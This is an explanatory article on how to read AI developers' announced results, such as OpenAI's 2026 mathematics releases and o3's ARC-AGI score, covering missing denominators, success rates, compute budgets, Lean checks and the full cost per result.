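# How to judge whether a published AI result shows the limit of what AI can do

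## What a single AI success does and does not show

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish striking results from their systems, including solutions to open mathematical problems, attacks on ciphers and record test scores. Much of what the public knows about the abilities of AI comes from these announcements, which are hard to interpret. A developer may have got its result on the first try or the thousandth, and may have spent a few dollars or hundreds of thousands. The result may be the best the system can do, its typical performance, or a lucky success picked from many failures. To tell which, a reader also needs to know how the result was produced.

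On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that an unreleased model called Astra had solved ten long-open problems, or at least found new results on them. According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token.

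### What the $2,000 leaves out

OpenAI called the ten results "a selection". Its announcement did not give the number of problems on which Astra had made no progress, or the number of failed attempts at these ten before it succeeded. The $2,000 covers only the search for solutions. It excludes the cost of writing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help, the cost of having the model translate each argument into a form that a computer can check, and any share of the cost of training Astra. OpenAI also calculated the figure using the prices of another model, Sol. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper by Adamczewski and Bloom that tests AI systems on open problems, reports that Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice as high.

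The sentence is also easy to misread. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post written the same day, Willison (2026) took $2,000 to be the price of each result, but did notice that the number of failures was missing. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared the figure to a lottery win in comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. Someone who wins 20,000 euros on a 20-euro ticket has done very well, unless they bought 5,000 euros' worth of tickets. Barro conceded that the analogy is limited, because failed attempts raise the cost of getting a proof without reducing its value.

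An attempt is one run of an AI system on one problem, or one coordinated group of runs. A result is the output of an attempt that people have accepted as correct and published. The success rate is the share of attempted problems that the system solved. It means little unless the reader knows what counted as "solved", such as a full proof or a partial advance. OpenAI's sentence gives ten results and a price, which are not enough to work out a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions of this kind "a numerator without a denominator".

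### How a model spends more on a problem

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model on a task, as opposed to training it. A budget is the most compute, money or time that an attempt may use.

"It solved the problem in one attempt" could describe twenty minutes of work by one model or a week of work by a thousand copies, because a single attempt can include several ways of using more computation. The simplest is to let a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate working before it answers, keep writing. It can try an approach, find a flaw and start again. Eventually the working exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had the model replace the older part with a summary, which let single runs continue for millions of tokens. Another way is to run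 many copies on the same problem in parallel and keep the best answer. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likened this to several students who work separately, compare solutions and hand in only the strongest. Developers can also set up a team of agents, in which one copy of the model splits up the work and delegates parts of it to others. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed their system to do this, although an earlier test on a different set of conjectures had found no gain from it.

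### Capability as a curve

The question "can AI solve this problem?" does not have a yes-or-no answer. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in a July 2025 post, writing that capability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a tool gets and on how people report its results. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao rewrote the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template with blanks: some tool, at some expense, with some level of human supervision, will accomplish some tasks with some success rate. Two people who disagree about the claim may have filled in the blanks differently.

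For a given system and problem, let p(b) be the probability that the system solves the problem within a budget b. This probability is zero when b is too small to write down a proof. It rises as b grows, but may level off well below 1 if the model starts repeating earlier attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated such curves by giving each run a generous cap and recording when it first reached a correct answer. For tasks that a run either solves or does not, their formula is

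S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever succeeded and 0 if it did not, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The last factor equals 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. In words, S(t) is the share of runs that had got there by the time they had used t tokens. If S(t) is still climbing at the cap, then the score at the cap is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out.

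Adamczewski and Bloom ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra several times on open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved problem 74, a question about colouring infinite graphs, in all six attempts, at costs of $47, $84, $150, $183, $218 and $271. A budget of $100 per attempt would have been enough for two of the six successes, $200 for four and $300 for all six. These counts are rough, because the attempts differed in their set-up and a model that can see a smaller budget may use it differently. On problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture about trees inside graphs, one attempt in three succeeded, at a cost of $363. None of the 172 completed attempts on 56 other conjectures succeeded. The statement "Astra can solve open Erdős problems" is true, but it leaves out how much the results depended on the problem and the budget.

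Curves like these help to separate three questions that a reader of an announcement tends to run together:

- What can the system do at most? This is its capability limit, or frontier: the hardest problems it can solve at a stated budget with the best known way of using it.
- What does it do typically? Typical performance is what the system achieves at an ordinary budget, on problems that nobody selected because it had succeeded on them.
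- What did its developer choose to show? A set of results chosen for display from a larger set of attempts is a showcase, and no curve will reveal how the developer chose.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to mistake a lucky or selected success for normal performance. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any given open problem and its developer tries a thousand of them. The system will produce about ten proofs, which will look just like proofs from a system that solves every problem it tries. Developers sometimes disclose such selection. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented an internal model's answers to ten research-level questions and explained that some were the best of a few attempts, as judged by people. To guard against flukes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solved it.

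It is also a mistake to treat results obtained on a small budget as the limit of what AI can do. AISI has a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested finished on a budget below 30 million tokens. Had the testers stopped at 10 million, they would have recorded a failure and might well have concluded that the task was beyond current AI. Similarly, the ten results of August 2026 averaged about $200 each, and treating them as the best Astra could do assumes that spending $20,000 per problem would have achieved nothing more. That may be true, since extra spending does little on some tasks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained about 0.3 of a point. But testers would have to spend more on the August problems to find out whether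 it helps there.

A result can be both a "showcase" and a "limit". Suppose a developer spends $100 on each of 100 open problems and solves eight. It then picks ten famous problems from the remaining 92, spends $50,000 on each, and solves one. In total, it has spent $510,000 and solved nine problems.

If the developer publishes only the solution to the famous problem, that is a showcase of one result out of 110 attempts, and it would badly mislead anyone who took it for typical. It is also probably close to the system's limit at $50,000, because the system failed on nine comparable problems at the same price. If the developer instead publishes the eight cheap solutions from the same set of attempts, it can truthfully announce "eight open problems for $800". This is also a showcase, but it is far below the limit, and a reader who took it for the limit would underrate the system.

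### What a Lean check covers

Many AI-written proofs now come with code in Lean, and announcements tend to mention this prominently. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as an answer to the "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result their work relies on. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean-verified mathematics that new proofs can build on. A small program called the kernel does the final check. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and have it checked independently.

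Lean code attached to a paper does not always prove what the paper claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In around 38 cases, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

A thorough check rules this out. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

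That settles whether the theorem is true, but not how often the system produces a success like this one, because all four criteria apply only to the finished proof. The Lean proof of problem 548 does not record the two attempts that failed, and it would look the same if two thousand had failed.

A Lean check also doesn't show whether an idea is new. Il Foglio's *What can we learn from Astra’s results on the ten maths problems?* (2026) reports that mathematicians traced key steps in two of the ten August results to papers from 2016 and 2019. The proofs remained valid, but OpenAI then withdrew its statement that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

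### Forecasts, safety decisions and purchases

Forecasters often track AI by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. When AISI raised the budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' horizon at 80% reliability rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the previous year also became about 60% steeper. On these figures, a forecaster who extrapolates from small budgets will underestimate what AI can do and predict new capabilities too late. A forecaster who extrapolates from showcases may mistake an increase in the number of attempts for an improvement in the model.

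A model's performance at both high and low budgets matters for safety decisions. McFadyen and colleagues observe that the first indicates what a well-funded actor could do with the model, and the second indicates what almost anyone could do. A dangerous ability that costs $50,000 per use calls for different precautions from one that costs $5.

Buyers mostly want to know how a model typically performs on their own problems. Unlike testers, they have no answer key, so they cannot tell which of five answers from a model is right unless there is an easy way to check, as with a Lean proof. In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only its first or last submission, which they consider closer to real use, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

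## How many problems were tried in two OpenAI releases

OpenAI released two batches of mathematical results in the second half of 2026. It released the first in August without saying how many problems its model had tried, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. For the October batch, it said the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which gives success rates from about 4% to about 9%, depending on what counts as a solution.

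### The ten results of August

The results OpenAI published on 1 August cover geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras, quantum complexity, cryptography and combinatorics. OpenAI wrote that all ten problems were of substantial interest to the mathematicians who work on them, and several to mathematics as a whole.

Some of the results answer a question completely. Astra showed that non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate, exist. Group theorists had not known whether they did. It disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that no two groups of a certain kind share the same von Neumann algebra, an object built from a group. It settled Ehrhart's conjecture by finding the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it. It also resolved three graph problems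 from the Erdős collection, numbers 146, 180 and 183.

Two more are theorems about difficulty. One shows that if two players who may share quantum entanglement cannot always win a single round of a game, their chance of winning many rounds played at once falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The other is about the closest vector problem, which is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point. This problem matters for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Astra proved that even a rough approximation is hard to compute.

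Each of the remaining results improves a known bound but leaves the exact answer open. Astra lowered the upper bounds on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space and on how many codewords a binary code can hold if any two must differ in at least a given number of places. It also raised the lower bound on the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is much harder to calculate.

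Each of these counts as one result, though a better bound and a settled conjecture are different achievements. The total of ten also depends partly on how the problems are grouped, since one of OpenAI's entries covers two of the Erdős problems.

OpenAI credited the mathematical arguments entirely to the model. It wrote that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean, and that they took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. The manuscripts run to 249 pages, according to a Forbes report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. OpenAI also released a narration of the model's thinking for each result. As Willison pointed out, a model reconstructed these narrations from unpublished reasoning, and OpenAI did not release the prompts.

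Not everyone liked the manuscripts. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the theorem on quantum games in 2016, found that the paper had too much routine set-up and that its key idea appeared deep in the fourth section without comment. Yuen presumed the proof was right, given the Lean code, but did not yet understand why anyone would have tried that approach.

The $2,000 covers all ten results, because OpenAI gives it as the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". It may not include failed attempts, since "needed", read strictly, leaves out any run that contributed nothing to a solution. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, also takes $2,000 as the total and objects that one has to add the cost of failed attempts.

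### The number missing in August

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi, wrote that "we did try other major problems without success". OpenAI had not solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Brown added that OpenAI had not spent a lot on each problem and could use much more computation. So OpenAI did not regard the ten results as the best it could get by spending more.

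Brown did not give a number. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the omission: "The missing number is the denominator". It also raised the questions of how much human guidance the model had received and what the failures had cost.

The circulating figure of 500 problems is a rumour. On 2 September the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a remark from the blog Galois Representations that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions. The only source given was "word on the math streets of SF", and the figure can't be checked against OpenAI's announcement. From this figure, theHigherGeometer calculated a success rate of about 2% and found it much less impressive than an announcement that OpenAI had given its model one famous problem about prime numbers and got a massive improvement. This preference is reasonable, because when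 a developer names a single problem beforehand and then reports the outcome, readers know how many problems were tried.

OpenAI's success rate depends on the missing number of problems tried. If it tried only these ten, the rate would be 100%, but if it tried 500, the rate would be 2%. The usual 95% confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 69% to 100% for ten out of ten, and from about 1% to 3.7% for ten out of 500. A mathematician with a similar problem could expect an answer in the first case, but at a 2% success rate it would take about fifty such problems to expect one.

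A single success can mean even less. Suppose a system has the same probability p of solving each of N problems, and success on one has no bearing on success on another. It fails on any given problem with probability 1 − p, and on all of them with probability (1 − p)^N. So

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A developer that tries enough problems is almost certain to have a success to announce, even if its system rarely succeeds. Suppose p = 0.2%, which means that the system fails 499 times in 500. If the developer tries 500 problems, the chance that the system fails on all of them is 0.998^500, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That chance rises to about 95% with 1,500 problems and to above 99.9% with 4,000.

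Ten successes are harder to get this way. With p = 0.2% and 500 problems, the expected number of successes is one, and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in ten million. If the rumour is right, the August results were not a fluke from a system with a 0.2% success rate. But a reader needs to know N to draw that conclusion. If OpenAI had tried 5,000 problems, such a system would have solved ten on average.

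The formula also treats all problems as equally hard, which they are not. If the system were certain to solve one of the 500 problems and unable to solve the other 499, the average chance would still be 0.2%, but the developer would always get exactly one success, on the same problem every time. To an outside reader, that success would look the same as a lucky one. Repeating the attempt would distinguish the two, as when Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in all six of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts.

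### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October OpenAI posted a much larger batch from another unreleased model, 722 manuscripts in all, on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that they came with Lean versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computation used and, this time, statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. An independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study advised OpenAI on the release.

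According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups. Most groups cover a single open problem and related results, and commentators generally treat the 372 groups as 372 problems. If some groups answer several of the 4,000 problems at once, dividing 372 by 4,000 slightly understates the share the model answered.

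OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Usually, then, no team of agents divided up the work, and no mathematician steered the model from one step to the next. The exceptions include a major result on the Riemann zeta function, which OpenAI obtained outside its standard procedure. A single prompt also doesn't necessarily mean a single run, because a developer can submit the same prompt many times.

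The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that spends the most time on a question. This average excludes the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress, so it doesn't show how long the model spent on them. It is also a mean, so a few very long runs could have raised it.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), published four days after the release, gives the most useful early breakdown. It reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, solutions to special cases of another 27%, and some lesser kind of progress on the remaining 10%. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, in which the model refuted a general claim by finding one case where the claim fails. Most of the others prove or disprove a universal statement.

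Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as "Fields Medal level", after the best-known prize in mathematics. One is about Hilbert's tenth problem. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model's 62-page paper extends this to fractions, a case that had remained open. But the paper relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

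This kind of dependence had already caused trouble on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript, and the other two had used the same construction. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low rate for a first day, but it includes only errors found by then, and few mathematicians could have read much of the collection in a day.

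Lean proofs reduce the need for such reading. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the papers had a complete Lean proof, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean code as it became available. In November, Xena reported that about 45% of the papers had some Lean code, though not always for the main theorem.

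### One release, several success rates

Dividing the 372 results by 4,000 gives 9.3%, the rate at which the model produced something that OpenAI considered worth publishing. The rate at which it solved open problems is lower, because more than a third of the results fall short of a full solution. If 63% of the 372 are full solutions, the model solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of those posed.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
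|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Any result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row assumes that the 42% applies to the 372 problems and not to the 722 manuscripts. It is a poor measure of the model's ability, because a correct proof without Lean code is still correct. It is better read as a minimum, since it counts only results that a computer had checked within four days. Even if each of the three withdrawn manuscripts was the only one on its problem, removing them would lower the top row only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

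Many problems have more than one manuscript, so dividing 722 manuscripts by 4,000 problems counts some successes several times and gives a misleading figure of 18%.

Which rate to use depends on the question. For estimating how often the model contributes to research, 9.3% might be a reasonable choice, since a special case of a hard conjecture can make a good paper. Someone who has bet that AI will settle a particular conjecture should start from 5.9%, then consider how that conjecture compares with the rest of the list.

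Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI's success rate on these problems was therefore at least 18%, about twice the rate for the whole list, and it was higher if OpenAI tried fewer than all 500. Either the AI ranking is a bad guide to importance, or important problems are not necessarily the hardest for this model.

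### Why the 45% rate is not comparable

Leech and colleagues call the October success rate "insanely impressive", but add that it is lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They link to a post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer for the 45%, but don't name the set of problems or explain what counted as solving one. (This 45% is unrelated to the 45% of papers that came with Lean code.) Without those details, readers can't tell from the two rates whether OpenAI's models got better or worse.

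Suppose a system solves 60% of obscure open problems, which few people have worked on, and 2% of famous ones. If 74% of the problems on a list are obscure, the system will solve about 45% of the list. If only 12.5% are obscure, the same system will solve about 9%. A better system could easily score lower than a worse one if its developers became more ambitious and gave it a harder list.

After OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge gave all ten August problems to Fable, Anthropic's model, with a generic prompt and no internet access. According to thezvi, Fable had solved five of them within a day. Its 50% success rate and Astra's rumoured 2% are not comparable measures of mathematical ability, because Alpöge used a list of problems that another AI had just solved, whereas OpenAI had started without knowing which problems an AI could solve.

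It is also unfair to compare the two models on these ten problems alone. The list consists of Astra's successes, so Astra's score on it has to be 100%. There may well be problems that Fable can solve and Astra cannot, but the list would exclude them. A fair comparison would give both models every problem that OpenAI tried in August, including the failures, at the same budget. thezvi thought OpenAI should at least have run its existing model, Sol, on the problems as a control, and suspected that it had not because the result would have been worse for marketing.

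The rate in OpenAI's two releases rose from a rumoured 2% in August to 9.3% in October. The October model may be much stronger, but the rise is not evidence of that, because OpenAI tried the two models on different lists of problems and the August figure is hearsay.

### Why a low rate can still be impressive

Attempts at unsolved problems are expected to fail, whether people or machines make them, so a system with a success rate of even 2% or 9% is solving problems that experts had not. The same rates would be dismal on a school exam, where the teacher knows that a good student can answer the questions.

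After proving the weaker theorem in 2016, Yuen always meant to return to the full version, which was one of a handful of favourite problems. About a month before the August release, Yuen gave it to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which made little progress. If Astra failed on 49 other problems for each one like this that it solved, that is disappointing for people who wanted the others solved, but the theorem on quantum games is just as much of an achievement.

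In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, at three to one, that within five years AI would not produce number theory papers worthy of a leading journal at a cost of $100,000 or less each. Litt conceded in August 2026. No such paper had appeared yet, but Litt thought it was only a matter of time. The bet limited the cost per paper but not how often the system could fail.

Enough guesses will produce some correct answers on a multiple-choice test, but they are extremely unlikely to produce a correct proof. With four options per question, a system that knows nothing will get about 125 out of 500 right, and a developer who publishes only those will have shown nothing. Almost every string of symbols that looks like a proof is wrong. If a proof has 100 steps and a guesser has to pick each one from ten plausible candidates, the chance of getting all of them right is 1 in 10^100,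 and trying 500 or 4,000 times makes no practical difference. Although p in the earlier formula can be small, it is effectively zero for a system that is only guessing.

Luck can still affect which problems a system solves, because the system may try the right approach early in one run and never in the next. Luck matters most for counterexamples, where a wide search can find an object with the right properties by chance. Even then, the system has to prove that the object works, and counterexamples were only about a fifth of the October results.

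A better objection is that "open for decades" does not always mean that experts tried for decades. thezvi noted that everyone considered the August problems important but that they had received relatively little attention. One mathematician thezvi quotes was awed by AI solutions in other fields but less so in their own, where they knew that only one person had seriously tried the problem in the past ten years. The number of human attempts is also unknown for most problems, because mathematicians rarely publish their failures. If only two people had tried a problem, an AI success may show mainly that someone finally spent a few hours on it.

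## What one result costs

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find its ten August results would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Its October results each took, on average, computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Both figures cover only the problems that the models solved. OpenAI also paid for failures, checking and people's time, and on hard problems the failures alone can cost many times as much as the successful runs.

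### The items on the bill

A full account of the cost of a result would include:

- the tokens of the run that succeeded
- other runs on the same problem that failed
- runs on problems that the system never solved
- checking, whether by mathematicians who read the proof or by a model that translates it into Lean
- writing up the result
- the time of the people who chose the problem, wrote the prompt, set up the system and watched over it

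The cost figures that circulate often cover only the successful run. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates the cost from OpenAI's 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. Rybin assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, or 2,400 pages, which comes to at most one or two million tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the highest price Rybin knew of for a model without extra machinery around it, the proof would have cost at most $100. At the $270 per million that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 Pro, it would have cost at most $540. Both estimates cover one successful run and depend on a guess about how heavily OpenAI had condensed the reasoning.

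The $2,000 for the August results leaves out most of the costs that OpenAI advises its own customers to count. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), published two weeks before those results, OpenAI tells companies to add up the full cost of the work, including employee time, human review, retries and rework, and divide it by the number of tasks that met the required standard. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, also recommends counting all costs, such as the cost of running experiments when the task is to improve a program.

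### Dividing by the success rate

Suppose each attempt at a problem costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. A developer who keeps going until something works pays c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the developer is back at the start with the same expected cost ahead. So the expected cost E satisfies

E = c + (1 − p)E

and solving for E gives

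E = c/p

METR credits this measure to a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues, who call it "cost-of-pass".

In a Mathstodon thread in July 2025, shortly after AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Terence Tao showed how reporting only successes can hide the cost of a result. If a tool spends $1,000 of computation on each attempt at an olympiad problem and succeeds 20% of the time, a solution costs $5,000 on average. If the developer reported only the successful runs, the cost would look like $1,000. Tao also compared aviation with space travel. Decades of work on jets made transatlantic flights affordable for middle-class travellers, but a crewed mission to the Moon still costs tens of billions of dollars more than half a century after the first landing. A milestone doesn't show whether a technology will become affordable, as flights did, or stay expensive,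 as Moon missions have.

The $5,000 in Tao's example is an average. One developer in five gets a solution for $1,000, while about one in nine still has no solution after spending $10,000 on ten attempts.

The formula also assumes that failures and successes cost the same. In practice a run can stop as soon as it finds a proof, while an unsuccessful run may continue until its budget is gone. If a success costs s and a failure costs f, the expected cost is

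s + f × (1 − p)/p

because a developer can expect (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. With $50 for a success, $500 for a failure and a 20% success rate, that is $50 plus four failures at $500, or $2,050. The successful run makes up about 2% of the bill.

Tao also noted that checking adds to the cost. If someone has to check every output at a cost of v, the expected cost per success becomes (c + v)/p. For a system that costs $300 per attempt and succeeds 6% of the time, computation alone comes to $5,000 per success. If a mathematician must also spend $500 worth of time checking each proof, the total rises to about $13,300, most of which pays for reading wrong proofs. Users avoid much of this expense if the model reports when it has failed or writes its proofs in Lean.

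When most attempts succeed, including the failures adds little to the cost of each success. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, five times each, and included the cost of wrong answers. With the model's default settings, 137 of the 150 answers were correct. A call cost 7.0 cents on average and a correct answer 7.7 cents. Failures add much more on open problems, where OpenAI's October model got a result on about one problem in eleven. If failures cost as much as successes, each result there costs about eleven times as much as a single attempt.

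### When another attempt does not help

Attempts aren't independent when a problem is beyond a system, because every retry will fail too. Suppose two systems attempt the same 100 problems, at $1,000 per attempt. System A has a 20% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. System B is certain to solve 20 of them and can't solve the other 80. After one attempt at each problem, both developers have spent $100,000 and have about 20 solutions, at about $5,000 each.

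Now both developers make up to four more attempts at each problem they haven't solved. System A's developer has then spent about $336,000 in total on about 67 solutions, which still cost $5,000 each. System B's developer has spent $420,000 in total and still has 20 solutions, which now cost $21,000 each. Dividing total spending by the number of successes gives the correct average cost of past successes for both systems, but it predicts the cost of the next success only for A.

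Current models seem closer to solving a few open problems reliably than to solving any of them occasionally. Rybin estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems when given one try, and asked whether it can solve a few of them reliably or any of them once in 250 tries. Rybin mostly favored the first explanation but called for more experiments.

The tests by Adamczewski and Bloom suggest the same thing. Astra succeeded in 7 of 181 attempts, or about 4%, but six of those successes came from its six attempts at problem 74. If every attempt had had a 4% chance, the probability of succeeding in all six would have been a few in a billion. An average price based on all 181 attempts would be far too high for problem 74 and far too low for most of the others.

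Retries can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. After a failure, a developer may change the prompt or pass on notes about what went wrong, which gives the next attempt a better chance of success.

### Tokens, dollars, hours and agents

Developers report effort in several units, and converting between them takes assumptions that can change the answer tenfold.

Token counts are a good measure of how much work one model did but a poor way to compare models, since a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. A model with a lower price per token can also cost more to use, because it may write far more hidden reasoning before it answers. Moon cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price actually cost more in roughly a third of 336 comparisons.

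A result's cost at list price is the number of tokens used multiplied by the developer's price per token. A customer would pay this much to repeat the work, if the model is on sale. The developer may have spent more or less, because the price can include a subsidy or a profit. An unreleased model has no list price, so OpenAI had to price its August results at another model's rates.

GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run, are a closer measure of the developer's own expense. Outsiders can seldom convert them into tokens, because they would need to know the chip type, the model size and how many requests each chip handles at once.

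Multiplying agents by hours gives the loosest measure. If 950 agents work for 21 hours, they put in about 20,000 agent-hours. An agent that writes nonstop at 50 tokens per second, which Rybin gives as a typical speed, produces 180,000 tokens an hour, so together they could write about 3.6 billion. The true number could be far lower, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a database search.

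A single "attempt" can include many lines of reasoning, each of which adds to the cost. Rybin prices one line of reasoning of 60,000 tokens at $1.80. An attempt that runs ten copies in parallel, takes each through ten rounds of writing and checking, and repeats this for ten research directions costs $1.80 × 10 × 20 × 10, where the 20 presumably counts a writing step and a checking step in each round. Rybin puts the total at $360, but the product is $3,600, or 2,000 times the price of one line of reasoning.

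In October, OpenAI used hours of a product's computation as its unit, which raises the same problem because OpenAI has not published how many copies of a model ChatGPT Pro runs at once. Leech and colleagues converted the three hours into "very roughly" 1 to 20 million tokens and "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000. They did not show their working, but Rybin's figures allow a check. At 50 tokens per second, one copy generates 540,000 tokens in three hours, so their token range corresponds to between 2 and 37 copies running at once. Rybin thinks Pro uses between 5 and 100. A hundred copies would generate 54 million tokens, well above the top of Leech and colleagues' range.

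The dollar range implies a price of $100 per million tokens at the low end and $50 at the high end. At GPT-5.5 Pro's list price of $270 per million tokens, the same tokens would cost between $270 and $5,400. These figures may be too high, because Pro's high price may already include the cost of running parallel copies. If so, charging for each copy's tokens would count that cost twice.

So the estimate of $100 to $1,000 could easily be several times too low. It still supports Leech and colleagues' conclusion that a typical October result did not need a swarm of 10,000 agents. At Rybin's speed, such a swarm would produce 1.8 billion tokens in an hour, which is 90 times the top of their token range.

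### From three hours to 32

OpenAI's three-hour average leaves out the failures. If the October model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it spent 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. At $100 to $1,000 for three hours, each result would have cost roughly $1,100 to $10,800, and the whole effort $400,000 to $4 million. Counting only the 234 or so full solutions as successes raises the average to about 51 hours each.

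That three hours went into every failure is an assumption. There were about 9.75 failed problems for each result, so if the model spent t hours on an average failure, the cost per result was

3 + 9.75 × t hours

Each result took about 13 hours if the model usually stopped failed attempts after one hour, and about 62 hours if it usually stopped them after six. Both totals are higher than the three-hour average for successful attempts because they include the time spent on failures.

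Even 62 hours is very little computation for an open research problem. At the top of Leech and colleagues' price range, it costs about $20,000, less than a mathematician earns in a year. A reader who corrects for failures should expect a price much higher than the announced one, but not necessarily high compared with the cost of human research. The estimate may also leave out the result on the Riemann zeta function, which Leech and colleagues presume took far more than three hours.

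### What an ARC-AGI puzzle costs

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored a record 87.5%. The estimated cost of that result has since risen tenfold and then fallen most of the way back.

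ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two scores for o3 on 100 private tasks. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The 1,024-sample run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per task. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to assume one.

| Date of the estimate | Price assumed per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
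| December 2024 | about $50 to $60 | about $3,000 to $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $530 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $4,560 |

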